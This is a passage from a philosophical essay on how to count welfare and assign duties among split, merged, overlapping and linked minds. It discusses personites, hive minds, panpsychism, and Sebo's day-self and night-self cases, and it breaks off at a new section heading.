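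Counting stages removes the perverse reward for the hospital's machine, but if successors count in full, it still leaves a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which many poor lives are preferred to a few good ones. Thornley imagines a world in which everyone is about to begin a wonderful life. Suppose each life would be worth 100. If surgeons instead immediately split each person into 101 people whose lives were worth 1 each, the total would be higher. Nothing is counted twice here, because the successors share almost no past.

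### Shorter lives within a life

Even a life that never splits may contain many overlapping subjects. If a person is made up of stages, there is also something made up of only the stages from birth to last Tuesday. The philosopher Mark Johnston calls such shorter-lived things *personites*. By Lewis's definition they aren't persons, because each is part of a longer collection of stages connected in the same way.

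Johnston argues that personites matter morally, and Kaiserman sets out Johnston's reasoning in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*. A person could have come into existence fully formed, died last Tuesday, and been like the personite in every intrinsic respect. That person would have had moral status. Things that are intrinsically alike have the same moral status, so the personite has it too.

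If personites have moral status, ordinary prudence looks cruel. Johnston's example is someone who puts up with tedious Hungarian lessons before a holiday in Hungary. The person gets the holiday too, but a personite that ends before it gets only the lessons. Similarly, a personite that begins after a promise has to help keep a promise it never made, and one that begins after a crime can be punished for something it didn't do.

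Personites create two problems, the first of which is about totals. If we divide an eighty-year life into single years and count every unbroken run of one or more years as a subject, a headache in the fortieth year belongs to 1,640 subjects, one in the tenth year to 710, and one in the last year to 80. Counting subjects would therefore make a headache in the fortieth year about twenty times as bad as the same headache in the last year. This is the same problem as that of large and small people, except that it involves length of life instead of body size, and state-counting solves it in the same way.

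State-counting doesn't solve the other problem, which is about compensation. If the lessons reduce welfare by 10 and the holiday adds 30, the total is 20 however many personites there are. For a utilitarian who counts states, that total is enough to justify the lessons. But anyone who thinks it wrong to make one subject suffer purely for another's benefit still has to justify the lessons to the personite that never reaches Hungary.

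Kaiserman responds by adopting stage theory. If people are single stages, no extended stretch of stages is exactly like a person, so Johnston's comparison fails. A stretch of a life is made up of things that matter morally but is not itself an object of concern, much like the sum of Kaiserman and Mick Jagger. One could object that there must still be many momentary things in the same place, some of which will last longer than others. Kaiserman replies that there is only one thing there, which stands in several relations to the future. What it ought to do depends on just one of these, the relation that matters in survival.

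In *The Personite Problem and the Stage-Theoretic Reply*, Noonan argues that the personite problem can be rebuilt against stage theory. In *The personite problem remains* (2025), he criticises a different solution by Montminy and Russo, who say that a personite shares the person's wish for a good time in Hungary and so gets what it wants when the person has one. Noonan gives the example of a seven-year-old girl whose father makes her do her homework. A personite that ends on her eighth birthday probably has no wish for an interesting job at twenty-one. His other example is an obese dog on a diet it hates, which has no such plans either. Kowalczyk, in *Johnston versus Johnston* (2022), argues that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites have the same moral status as persons.

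Noonan's examples are a serious difficulty for any solution that relies on what the personite wants, but Kaiserman's solution doesn't rely on that. Whatever the girl doing her homework wants at seven, ordinary growth and memory connect her to the woman with the job, and on stage theory this relation makes it true that *she* will benefit. Someone who finds the relation too weak for the later benefit to count as compensation will want a different theory of persons, but the same complaint would apply to every sacrifice that anyone makes for their own future.

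### Merging two patients for an operation

Fusion raises the counting question in reverse. Roelofs and Sebo imagine two people who each need an extremely painful procedure. Doctors can temporarily merge their minds, so that during the merger there is one stream of consciousness, filled with pain. The case raises the question of whether merging the two minds halves the suffering.

Merging two patients' minds might not reduce the number of pains. Two bodies are still being operated on, and if the merged mind felt both procedures at once, it might have two pains or one that was twice as bad. Suppose, then, that it feels a single pain with a badness of 10, no worse than either patient would have felt alone.

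For a state-counter, merging the patients reduces total suffering from 20 units to 10. Holism makes little difference during the operation, because the patients then share their fears and wishes as well as the pain, but it matters more before and after. If each patient separately suffers 3 units of dread beforehand, merging reduces the total from 26 to 16.

For a subject-counter, the total depends on which subjects exist during the operation. If both patients stop existing for its duration and a third subject takes their place, only one subject suffers and the total is 10. If both patients persist and share the stream, the total is 20, and merging them has achieved nothing. Lewis's definition could give 40 if each patient is continuous, through the merged stage, with *each* of the two people who wake up. There are then four routes through the operation, from either patient to either successor,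 and so four persons who share the pain. Lewis's view gives 20 only if the separation restores each patient's own memories and character in a way that keeps the two lives separate.

Roelofs and Sebo leave the case open and expect people to have mixed intuitions about it. Their holism concerns how the parts of a mind fit together at one time, whereas this case depends on how minds are related over time. Intuitions conflict because each patient would suffer just as much with the merger as without it, and so has no selfish reason to ask for it, but a hospital that used it would contain one agonised stream of consciousness instead of two.

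The pie case raises some difficulty for people who say that nothing has improved. In both cases, a single stream of experience belongs to two or more lives that are separate at some other time. Someone who counts the eater's pleasure once, even though the eater will later become a hundred people, seems to have the same reason to count the merged patients' pain once, even though they were two people before the operation.

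They could resist by treating the past and the future differently. Perhaps two people who already exist can both survive in a merged mind, while one person can't already be two just because a split is planned. This is close to common sense, and it would explain why the patients seem to have two claims to relief while the eater has only one claim to pie. But it requires a theory of persons, unlike Lewis's, on which the past helps determine who is present now and the future doesn't. State-counters can reach a total without such a theory, but they have to accept that merging the patients makes things better even though neither suffers any less.

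## Does connecting minds change how much welfare there is?

In the hospital example, the merged patients felt a single pain that was assumed to be no worse than either would have felt alone. An actual link between two minds might instead intensify what they feel, dull it, or produce feelings that neither would otherwise have had. The total welfare of connected minds therefore depends on which experiences the link causes, as well as on how shared experiences are counted. If the linked minds form a larger mind, the total also depends on how that mind fares compared with them.

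### Amplification and suppression

In his 2022 talk, Sebo suggests that a link might have two opposite effects. It could amplify pleasure, because two people who share a pleasure might each notice how good it is and take further pleasure in having it. It could also suppress pleasure, because the link takes up mental resources that might otherwise have produced pleasure directly. Sebo tentatively holds that a shared pleasure counts once, plus any further pleasures it causes. If Anna and Ben share a pleasure of 10 and each gets 2 more from being glad of it, the total is 14.

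Whether 14 is an improvement depends on what would have happened without the link. If Ben would have felt nothing, the link has added 4. If each of them would have had a separate pleasure of 10, a state-counter has to say that the link has reduced the total from 20 to 14, although both people feel better than they would have separately.

Amplification can also happen between minds that only exchange copies. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a pleasure of 10, and the link gives each of them an extra pleasure equal to a fraction *f* of what the other feels. Each then feels *x* = 10 + *fx*, so *x* = 10/(1 − *f*). If *f* is 0.2, each feels 12.5 and the total rises from 20 to 25. If running the link also reduces each person's original pleasure by a fraction *c*, the total is 20(1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), which is more than 20 whenever *f* is greater than *c*. This sketch leaves out whatever stops real feelings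 from growing without limit as *f* approaches 1, but it shows that amplification and suppression can occur together. Amplification isn't good in itself, because the same loop would turn two pains of 10 into two pains of 12.5.

The best evidence would come from a link that an experimenter could switch off. If amplification occurs, the same chocolate should give Anna more pleasure with the link on, especially when Ben is enjoying something too. Ordinary company can also increase pleasure, so the experiment would need a comparison in which Anna knows how Ben feels but the link is off. If suppression occurs, pleasures that have nothing to do with Ben should weaken while the link is in heavy use. Sebo's version of suppression also concerns what the brain could have done with the same resources. Switching the link off would show this only if the brain then put them to another use.

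Any such experiment would rely heavily on what people say they feel. The Global Priorities Institute lists as unsolved problems how to turn self-reports into a scale with equal steps and how to compare one person's answers with another's. Comparing Anna only with herself avoids the second problem, though the link might change how she uses the scale. The Hogan twins can't provide this evidence because, although moods may spread between them, nobody knows how happy either would be without the bridge.

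### Does a bigger experience matter more?

Merging two minds might turn two experiences into one bigger experience. Trammell (2024) argues in *Experience size* that experiences differ in size as well as in intensity, and that a big pain is worse than a small one of the same intensity. He compares this to the visual field. When someone regains sight in a blind eye, their visual field grows, and the things they already saw don't shrink to make room. Trammell thinks the whole of a subject's experience at one moment can grow in the same way, so two aching arms are worse than one, even if the ache is no more intense in any one place.

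Trammell describes a disagreement about the welfare of split-brain patients with Bob Fischer, who led work at Rethink Priorities on comparing welfare across species. Both assume that splitting the brain creates two streams of experience. Fischer thinks each stream can feel nearly as good or as bad as the original. If each can feel 99% as bad, putting a split-brain patient in an ice bath is 1.98 times as bad as putting someone with an intact brain in it. Trammell thinks each stream is about half the size of the original, so the total is roughly unchanged, perhaps 0.99 times what it was before.

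If surgeons could rejoin the hemispheres, Fischer's figures imply that the suffering in the ice bath would fall by almost half, while Trammell's imply that it would hardly change. By the same reasoning, suppose doctors merged the minds of two people in ice baths. If size matters, the merged mind would have one experience twice as big as either person's, and about as bad as the two it replaced. So even if bigger experiences matter more, merging minds might not add anything to the total.

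Trammell also leans towards a stronger claim, that the capacity for welfare grows faster than the number of neurons. Joining two brains would then tend to increase the total. He finds it suspicious that dividing a brain into more and more smaller working brains should keep multiplying its welfare, when dividing it all the way into loose neurons would leave none. But this pattern is not so strange, since cutting up a long rope also yields more and more skipping ropes until the pieces are too short to skip with. Trammell admits that people who care more about big-brained animals than about insects may simply favour minds like their own.

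A former Rethink Priorities researcher raised a different objection in the comments on Trammell's post, arguing that the unpleasantness of pain may have no location even though its sensory side does. The brain seems to use some of the same structures for an injured hand, for sympathy and for rejection, and rejection doesn't hurt in any particular place. Trammell replied that people plainly feel pain in one hand and not the other, and that a feeling tied to the burning hand guides action better than a general sense that things have got worse. The researcher answered that attention could guide action by picking out the right part of the sensory field.

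People can agree that two aching arms are worse than one and still disagree about whether the unpleasantness has spread or a single overall feeling has become more intense. Strong holism about valence fits the second description better, since it ties unpleasantness to the whole experience. A strong holist therefore can't assume that a merged mind in two ice baths suffers as much as two separate people would.

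### Must an unpleasant whole have unpleasant parts?

When linked minds form a hive mind, it may have pleasures and pains of its own. Roelofs and Sebo's Hedonic Emergence question is whether a pleasant or unpleasant experience must have parts that are themselves pleasant or unpleasant. If so, we could rule out suffering in the hive by finding that none of its members' experiences felt bad. Otherwise, the hive could be in agony while no member felt any discomfort.

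The main argument that the parts must have valence comes from the debate about panpsychism. In *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism* (2024), Gottlieb and Fischer argue that if a person's pain consists of tiny experiences, we should in principle be able to work out from those experiences why the whole is painful. They can't see how we could do this unless the tiny experiences have some form of valence too. Galen Strawson accepts panpsychism for a similar reason. As Goff explains in *Experiences Don't Sum*, Strawson rejects "brute emergence", in which one thing arises from another in a way that not even God could understand. He thinks consciousness would have to arise in this way if matter were wholly unconscious.

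Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What*, reply that valence might come from an arrangement of neutral elements. They mention Freud's idea that the mind must organise raw excitations before it can seek pleasure and avoid pain. Freud's idea gives some sense of how valence might arise this way, but it isn't evidence that it does. Such emergence needn't be brute, because the arrangement could explain the valence, much as the order of the words explains why a sentence is insulting when none of its words is.

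Holism supports the idea that valence can emerge, but doesn't prove it, because valenced ingredients might be necessary even if they don't determine how the whole feels. Introspection doesn't help much either. A scene may be beautiful only because of how its parts fit together, but Trammell thinks the pleasure could still belong to the points in the visual field, each affected by the rest.

### Can unhappy parts make a happy whole?

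The Hedonic Alignment question is whether, when a mind and its parts all have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, the valences of those experiences must match. Roelofs and Sebo think they need not, but expect a closer match when each part makes up more of the whole. It might be hard for a mind to be pleased if both its halves were displeased, but easy if it had a million small parts, all of them displeased.

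Counting connections helps to explain why. A mind might consist of billions of elements whose relations to each other affect how it feels. Dividing the elements into two halves leaves about half of all pairs within the same half, but dividing them into a million equal parts leaves only about one pair in a million within the same part. Each part then lacks almost all the structure that could make the whole pleasant.

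By the same count, dividing a mind into two halves gives only a weak guarantee that their welfare matches the whole's, since half the pairs still have one member in each half. For example, one half of a person's mind might feel the fear of a horror film without realising that it is fiction, while the other half knows this and is bored. Neither half enjoys the film, but the whole person feels the fear and knows that it is harmless, a combination that horror fans like. A strong holist should therefore expect even large parts to differ in welfare from the whole fairly often. Weak holism gives a better reason to expect a match, because the whole would keep any unpleasantness that the fear and boredom have in themselves.

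The case of the million parts depends even more on holism. On any theory of valence, a single small part can easily be unhappy in a happy mind. But a million parts make up the entire mind, just as two halves do. If the welfare of the whole were the sum of the welfare of its parts, a million parts at −0.00001 would give a whole at −10, as would two halves at −5. The small size of the parts matters only if the relations between them can outweigh what they feel separately. Roelofs and Sebo conclude that nobody should assume that a future human hive mind would feel as its members do. Their warning is sensible, but its strength depends on how much of valence is holistic.

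Matching also depends on whether the whole and the parts share states. *Panpsychism's problem of evil* (Coleman 2025) quotes a worst case from the philosopher Evan Williams, in which the United States contains 300 million slaves: the bored and frustrated right hemispheres of its inhabitants. If that frustration were part of each person's experience, it would be a large part, so Americans' contentment would be some evidence that it doesn't exist. If only the hemisphere felt it, their contentment wouldn't be evidence either way.

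Coleman imagines a letter from his visual cortex, which calls itself Vincent. Vincent processes images all day and through Coleman's dreams, with no body, no friends and no choice of what to look at. He isn't in much pain, but he complains that he lacks most of what makes life good for a sophisticated conscious being, while the whole person enjoys the results of his work. Coleman suggests that Vincent might have his own stream of experience, with a copy of its contents added to Coleman's. The two would then share no states, and nothing would make their welfare match. Holism about valence wouldn't make it match either, because most of what is bad about Vincent's life isn't how it feels.

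Vincent is easy to pity because he reads philosophy and dreams of eating in a restaurant, but a real visual cortex, even if conscious, probably has no such wishes. Coleman answers that what matters most is whether something could be an agent if it had the right connections. He cites an experiment in which researchers routed visual signals to the auditory cortex of ferrets, which reorganised so that the animals could see with it. The experiment is good evidence that cortex is adaptable, but it doesn't show that a region with no wish for another life is badly off without one.

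### If every particle has a point of view

Constitutive panpsychism would make everyone a kind of layered hive mind. Whether this multiplies welfare depends on emergence and alignment as well as on the rule for counting. If only the whole person's experience has valence, a pain of 10 units still counts as 10. Suppose instead that the parts of the pain are unpleasant too, that their unpleasantness adds up to that of the whole, and that a person has five levels of subject, from particles up to the whole brain. Each level then contains 10 units of pain, so the total is 10 under state-counting and 50 under subject-counting. Coleman favours subject-counting. He says that if two largely overlapping conjoined twins had a single tumour, each would need their own medical counselling.

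Multiplying everyone's pleasures and pains by five wouldn't change any choice between one person and another. It would matter when comparing beings with different numbers of levels, and panpsychists disagree about how many levels there are. Universalists, such as Roelofs, think every collection of things has some sort of consciousness, so there would be a vast number of overlapping subjects. On a version of panpsychism inspired by Integrated Information Theory, a plant's cells would probably be conscious but the plant as a whole would not.

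It is also doubtful that particles feel good or bad. Tomasik suggests that electrons show a very crude form of pain avoidance because they move away from each other. Roelofs and Kuske point out that this movement would fit an electron that enjoys distance just as well as one that suffers from being close. This might mean that electrons have feelings we can't identify, or it might be evidence that their behaviour is too simple to go with either enjoyment or suffering. Gottlieb and Fischer think panpsychism probably means that more beings matter morally but has little practical significance, because nobody knows what harms an electron.

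That reply works better for an electron in a rock than for one in a brain. If a person's pain consists of the unpleasant experiences of particles, we know that those particles suffer when the person does. Even so, the practical advice would rarely change. As long as the particles' experiences are unpleasant when the person's are, relieving the person's pain also relieves theirs. The advice would change only if the two didn't match, and then nobody would know whether the particles' experiences were pleasant or unpleasant.

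### Where does one mind stop?

The division into five distinct levels is a simplification. Tomasik finds welfare hard to add up because minds are nested inside each other as well as fuzzy at the edges. He uses a well-known thought experiment in which the people of China telephone each other to carry out the same functions as the neurons of a brain. If functionalism is correct, the country has a mind, and its citizens keep theirs. Counting the citizens and the country would be easy, but there may be other minds to count too. If one caller who contributes little dropped out, the remaining callers could still run a mind, so it is unclear whether China minus that person was a further mind all along.

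In this example, the country's feelings are made up of the citizens' telephone calls, not the citizens' feelings. So the country isn't a hive mind in the sense that requires shared states, and its mood could differ completely from theirs, since it might be overjoyed while every caller was bored.

Tomasik considers several ways to decide which minds to add up:

- Counting only the smallest minds, or only the largest, leaves out feelings that really exist.
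- Counting every possible collection of matter gives absurd numbers. A universe of 10⁸⁰ atoms contains 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ collections, including one that consists of half your brain and half the brain of a stranger on another continent.
- Counting only connected collections still includes your body together with a cubic centimetre of air in front of your forehead.
- Looking for the smallest system that carries out the functions of a particular feeling, such as fear, gets rid of the air. But there may be an astronomical number of kinds of feeling, and a short list could omit important ones.

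Counting states also solves the problem of the air, as it did the problem of extra subjects in a larger person. But it doesn't show which systems have feelings, or whether two slightly different processes in one brain are one feeling or two. These boundaries may be as fuzzy as the boundaries of minds. Tomasik notes that other goals face a similar problem, since anyone who wanted to maximise love or knowledge would also have to decide what counts as one instance of it. For now he would concentrate on animals and similar agents, in case they are vastly more sentient than anything else.

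### One web or many separate minds?

Roelofs and Sebo end by asking whether a web of overlapping minds would contain more happiness, or more value, than a set of separate ones. They leave the question open, but an example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose there are enough resources for 100 good experiences at a time, and a mind with ten of them has a welfare of 10. The resources could support ten separate minds, or a web of 19 minds that all share the same five experiences and each have five more of their own.

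If each experience is worth 1 in itself, a state-counter finds a total of 100 in either arrangement, while a subject-counter finds 100 in the separate minds and 190 in the web. Suppression would reduce the web's advantage. If the links used up the resources for ten experiences, the web would contain 17 minds and its total would be 90 for a state-counter and 170 for a subject-counter. A state-counter would then prefer the separate minds unless amplification made up the difference.

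Holism changes this result, because strong holists count overall states of mind rather than the experiences within them, and each of the 17 minds has its own overall state. If those states were as good as the states of separate minds, a strong holist would also get a total of 170 from the web. So strong holism would make it efficient for minds to share their pleasures. But sharing would also make the web more fragile. If the five shared experiences became painful, they could spoil all 17 lives at once, whereas a fault in one of the ten separate minds would not affect the other nine.

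## What do connected minds owe each other?

In a web of overlapping minds, two members might want different things from the experiences they share, and one might be able to get its way by force. Whether that would be wrong depends partly on whether the two are related like separate people or like parts of one person. People have *other-regarding* duties to each other, such as respecting each other's choices. Many philosophers think people also have *self-regarding* duties, such as a duty to improve their own character, but these allow much more forceful methods. For example, it can be sensible to hide your own cigarettes to stop yourself smoking, but it would be high-handed to do the same to a friend.

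Sebo uses a day self and a night self to argue that one body can contain two units of moral concern. In his example, you are on a road trip and want to leave early tomorrow. You know that you can't if you drink tonight, and that by evening you will want to drink. You could bargain with your night self by planning an early night tonight and a late one tomorrow. Or you could pour the beer down the drain, take a sleeping pill and lock yourself in your room. Most philosophers see nothing wrong with drugging yourself and locking yourself in, though it would be outrageous to do that to a friend.

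### The case for a single moral unit

The usual explanation is that the day self and the night self are so closely connected that they are one moral unit, and a unit can't violate its own rights. The best-known defence of something like this is Christine Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a 1989 reply to Parfit. Korsgaard supposes for the sake of argument that Parfit is right that no deep fact makes you identical to whoever will have your body next year. She argues that you still have practical, rather than metaphysical, reasons to regard yourself and that person as the same agent.

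Her argument begins with a single moment of decision. According to *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019), which compares Korsgaard with Kant, anyone making a decision must think of themselves as one self that responds to reasons and combines its activities into one action. If half of you wants to get up and half wants to stay in bed, your body will still do only one. The same reasoning applies over time, because to carry out a plan of life you must think of yourself as one continuing person. Studying for an exam makes little sense unless you regard whoever will sit it as yourself. On this view, pouring away the beer is self-control, because one agent is carrying out its own plan.

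Korsgaard is right that a shared body needs a single decision, but this doesn't settle how the decision should be made. Two people carrying a piano downstairs also have to move as one, but that doesn't entitle either to drug the other. A bargain between the day self and the night self would produce one course of action just as well as a sleeping pill would. Korsgaard could reply that a person who deliberates stands back from both desires and decides for themselves, rather than refereeing between two parties. That describes deliberation well when it works, but the day self takes the sleeping pill because it expects the night self to deliberate too and reach a different conclusion.

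Another difficulty, raised in notes on Korsgaard for a 1999 Pomona College course on personal identity, is that conclusions drawn from the practical standpoint seem to presuppose some theoretical ones. For example, the need to act as one depends on having one body. Anna and Ben have two bodies, so they need to agree at most about her left hand. The argument from agency therefore seems to unify connected minds only for activities in which they can't act separately.

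The philosopher David Shoemaker offers a different basis for moral units. In *Selves and moral units*, Shoemaker (1999) finds it unclear why what Parfit calls a "self" should count morally at all. He answers with Moderate Reductionism, the view that selves are units for both morality and prudence. *Disintegrated persons and distributive principles* (Shoemaker, 2002) stresses that psychological connectedness can hold to different degrees, both within one person and between distinct persons. If strong connectedness makes a moral unit, two people with a rich enough link between their minds could form a single unit. An old man could also be a separate unit from the boy he once was.

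A defender of this view can explain why close connection should make force more acceptable. Force between strangers is objectionable partly because one of them loses something while the other benefits. If the night self gives up a drink, the self who enjoys the early start will have the same memories and most of the same projects, so the benefit goes to someone closely connected to the self who gave it up. But this justifies restraint only when the restrained self cares about the benefit. Two minds could share nearly all their beliefs and wishes and still disagree about the one thing at issue, and the one who is overruled may not feel that their other agreements make up for the loss.

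Alternatively, connectedness may matter for prudence but have little to do with duties. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that Parfit's conclusions about what matters in survival don't have the consequences for moral theory that Parfit drew from them. Register (2023), in *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, proposes that persons matter because each is the object of a pattern of self-concern. That would make most people one unit despite their changing moods, since at any given time they usually care about their whole future. Linked minds would presumably remain several units until they came to care about themselves as a whole. This has some appeal, but if self-concern were all that mattered, a dominant mind could weaken its partner's claims by teaching it not to care about itself.

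### The poet and the punk

Sebo argues for the opposite view with a story in which you and Doug slowly become one person. You are a poet who gets up early and rarely drinks, and Doug is a punk musician who starts his day with a six-pack. An evil scientist scans both brains, destroys both bodies and builds a new one that has your psychology from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and Doug's the rest of the time. Neither of you remembers anything the other does.

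Sharing a body with Doug gives you far more to quarrel about, such as sleep, hangovers and face tattoos. Doug could get his way by taking drugs that make you catatonic all day and leaving a note that threatens worse. Sebo thinks this would obviously be wrong. The two of you should instead agree on fair "bodily laws", perhaps by passing notes. For example, you might each allow the other four hours of sleep, and Doug might get tattoos where your clothes will cover them.

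The scientist then adds the other connections that philosophers have thought important. First he gives you and Doug a single chain of memory, so that each wakes up remembering what the other did. Next he has each of you inherit most of the other's beliefs, desires and aims. Finally you both come to tell one story about yourselves, in which "Doug" is "how I feel during the night". By then you are an ordinary person who sometimes wants a drink in the evening. Sebo argues that none of these changes removes the duty to compromise, because you still disagree about how to live and have to live together.

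He says this is because you and Doug are always in the circumstances of justice. He takes these circumstances from the political philosopher John Rawls: the parties have different ends, share a territory and scarce resources, have roughly similar powers, act partly from self-interest and partly from benevolence, and are vulnerable to attack. Two selves in one body meet these conditions as well as two citizens do. Their territory is the body, and their resources include health and energy.

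Because the story begins with two people, readers who have come to know Doug may keep protecting him out of loyalty, and may feel nothing similar for the evening moods of someone who was always one person. Sebo anticipates a different objection, that he relies on a series of changes too small to notice, and replies that each change is large and tests a separate theory of what makes a moral unit. That reply doesn't address the worry about loyalty, so the argument depends mostly on the circumstances of justice.

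Those circumstances may be too easy to meet. Sebo says it is enough for two selves to disagree sometimes. Then somebody who resolves at nine not to eat biscuits and wants one at eleven might contain two parties with duties to each other, and a long life would contain a great many. These parties would resemble personites, the shorter-lived subjects that seemed to make learning Hungarian cruel. Sebo could require each party to have its own conception of a good life, and a craving for biscuits is hardly that. The poet and the punk would still count as separate parties, but many everyday struggles with temptation would fall outside the scope of justice.

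### When may one self restrain another?

Sebo (2014), in *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism*, proposes that a person's selves must commit to a fair set of laws, and that each may force another to do something only as far as enforcing those laws requires. In Sebo's example, a day self wants to be home by midnight and a night self wants to stay out until two. If coming home at one is a fair compromise, the day self may trick or coerce the night self into coming home at one, but not at midnight. Some selves can't keep to any compromise, so someone who never has one drink without having ten may do everything possible to prevent the first.

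Compromise isn't always possible. You can't half marry, and if part of you wants to live in Texas and part in New York, one part will mostly lose. Sebo replies that politics has the same problem, and that a fair procedure has to give each party's interests equal consideration but doesn't have to make everyone equally happy.

On this view, close connection still affects what minds owe each other. A friend's bedtime is not your business, but if you shared a body with him, you could ask him to be in bed by two and, in an extreme case, slip a sleeping pill into his food. The closer two selves are, the more they have to settle together and the more often one may need to hold the other to what they agreed. Bargaining also becomes easier. Once you and Doug share memories, you can simply intend to have two drinks and come home, and he will remember the intention and may recognise it as a fair offer.

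So the two views often give the same advice about the beer. They differ when the day self could have a reasonable compromise but would rather get its way completely. Locking the door then wrongs the night self if there are two moral units, but if there is only one, it may be unwise but wrongs nobody. In his 2022 talk, Sebo allows coercion and physical restraint only as a last resort.

Utilitarians can reach a similar policy without talking about rights between selves. Sebo lists indecision, acting against one's own judgement, half-heartedness and false beliefs as familiar drawbacks of conflict within a person. But a person with a work personality and a family personality can also try out different ways of life, do each job better, fall back on one personality when the other suffers a loss, and learn from their disagreement. Since nobody knows in advance how unified a given person should be,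 Sebo concludes that it is better to tolerate the conflict than to impose whichever values are dominant. This is sensible advice, but it protects the weaker self only while that uncertainty lasts. If silencing the night self would clearly produce more pleasure overall, a utilitarian has no reason to object.

### Restraining a later self

Parfit's view falls between these two. In his 1973 essay *Later selves and moral principles*, he holds that personal identity consists of continuities that come in degrees, and that its moral weight depends on how strong the psychological connections are. When these connections weaken, someone may deserve less punishment for an old crime, and an old commitment may bind them less. By the same reasoning, restraining a later self becomes more like interfering with another person.

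This makes some kinds of restraint harder to justify and others easier. Locking up the alcohol because sobriety is good for the night self is paternalism, since you are imposing your idea of its good on something like another person. Locking it up to spare the morning self a hangover is more like protecting a third party from harm, which even people who dislike paternalism usually allow.

Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age, he does ask. She may feel that she made her promise to a different man, who is no longer there to release her from it. The case is hard because the young man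 made a serious commitment, but the older man will lose his land if she keeps her promise.

Dementia raises a similar conflict in ordinary medicine. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether carers should be guided by the values someone held before the illness or by the person's present views. He points out that people don't ordinarily judge someone's best interests by what that person used to care about. A woman who gave up religion at forty has no duty to go to church for the sake of her earlier self. If the earlier self has more authority in dementia, the weak connection between the two selves can't be the only reason, because it would seem to reduce that authority. A better reason may be that the later self has lost some of its ability to form and revise values, in which case the two selves can no longer bargain as equals.

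### Agreeing to a link

The day self and the night self take turns, so the day self can pour away the beer while the night self is absent and can't object. Minds with a live link are awake together and can consult each other, so neither can use the common excuse for force that the other couldn't be asked. But each can also resist while the other is restraining it, so a disagreement could become a physical struggle for control of the same arm.

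Before they are linked, Anna and Ben are plainly two people, and on either view the surgeon needs consent from both. It is less clear what they should be asked to consent to. A link between two hands is a limited commitment, like sharing a house, but one that carries desires and beliefs will change the people who agreed to it, perhaps within days. If Parfit is right that commitments lose some of their force as connections weaken, consent given beforehand can't bind the later minds for long, and they ought to have regular chances to reconsider.

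Approval given afterwards is poor evidence too. Suppose Ben is enthusiastic about the link, Anna isn't, and the link spreads enthusiasm. A week later both are delighted with it. Any link that passed on a liking for itself would produce this result, even if Anna had good reasons for her doubts. Sebo says the best way to deal with disagreement between selves is to live with it on fair terms, rather than condition them to have the same preferences. Somebody who thinks connected minds form one unit has more trouble explaining what would be wrong with spreading Ben's enthusiasm, since on that view it looks like one mind reaching a decision.

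Consent also can't be the source of all the duties between connected minds. The Hogan twins never agreed to be joined, but surely they owe each other fair treatment. That duty must come from how they live now.

### Privacy between minds

Two minds joined by a link that carries memories can't keep secrets from each other. After the second stage of Sebo's story, Doug knows all your secrets, though you never chose to tell him. He can still decide whether to tell anyone else, so a duty of confidentiality replaces the duty not to pry. One advantage of losing secrecy is that neither of you can plot against the other unnoticed.

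Connected minds also have a duty to be careful about what they put into each other's memory, a duty that hardly arises between separate people. The roommate who inherits the memory of a horror film would have a claim of this kind. Sebo takes the duty much further. If fair terms between you and Doug rule out actions that the other finds especially troubling to remember, and Doug can't bear to remember eating lima beans, he may ask you not to eat them, and in an extreme case stop you. Sebo says that almost nothing is then up to you alone.

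This seems too restrictive, because it could let the more squeamish person decide for both. A fair bargain would have to weigh how much you would miss lima beans against how much the memory would bother Doug, and give some weight to the value of deciding small things without asking. Better technology might help. If the link had a filter, each of you could block the memories you disliked without limiting what the other ate.

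On the view that closely connected minds form a single unit, they can't violate each other's privacy, because people can't spy on themselves. That is easy to accept for two moods in one head, but much harder for two minds that talk, disagree and feel exposed in front of each other, even if they share most of their memories.

### Whose arm is it?

Both Hogan twins seem able to move Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg. Whether or not they are one unit, they need some arrangement for using these limbs, or the arm will jerk about uselessly. They could take turns, or agree that either may stop a movement but both must consent to start one. The second arrangement favours whichever twin prefers to do nothing, so they might want exceptions for eating and emergencies.

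It may also matter that the arm is attached to Krista, though owning it and controlling it are separate matters. If an injury to the arm would hurt her more, or leave her more disabled, a fair arrangement would give her more say over risks to it, but not necessarily over harmless uses such as waving to a friend.

Similar reasoning helps with Anna's carpentry. Ben can't control her hand, but he will feel pain if the hammer hits it. That gives him a claim to some consideration, such as a warning before she starts and a thick glove on the hand that holds the nail. It probably doesn't give him a veto, because carpentry is a large part of Anna's life and an occasional pain is a small part of his. The balance would change if she took up bare-knuckle boxing and he was in agony every weekend. Neither side of the debate would object to this answer, because Anna and Ben are connected so slightly that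 almost everyone would count them as two.

### Leaving

If Anna wants the link removed and the only effect on Ben is that he stops feeling her aches, she may have it removed. But suppose they have been linked for ten years and Ben's brain has come to rely on hers for his memories of that time, so that he would lose them without the link. Judith Jarvis Thomson described a similar dependence in a 1971 thought experiment, in which strangers connect a sleeping person's kidneys to a dying violinist, who needs them for nine months. Thomson argues that it would be kind to stay connected but that the violinist has no right to it.

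Anna's position is different because nobody kidnapped her. If she agreed to the link knowing that Ben would come to depend on it, he has some claim to advance notice, and perhaps to a slow disconnection while he writes things down or his brain relearns what it can. That claim doesn't extend to keeping her linked for life, because the link runs through her own mind, and few promises are strong enough to justify holding somebody's mind against their will for decades. It is much less clear that she may leave if doing so would kill Ben, as separating some conjoined twins would kill one of them.

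Threatening to leave raises a different problem from leaving, because a partner who could leave unharmed can get almost anything by mentioning the possibility. In Sebo's story, Doug threatens to make sure that you never write another book unless you obey him, and Anna could quietly do much the same to Ben. Fair terms would therefore need to limit how she may use her right to leave, for example by fixing the notice period in advance.

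If close connection had made them one moral unit, disconnection would be a risky operation that the unit performed on itself. Nobody would be wronged when Ben lost ten years of his life, because the only party involved would have chosen the operation. This is a serious problem for the view, although its defenders could answer that two minds that want to separate are already no longer one moral unit.

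### May the whole silence a part?

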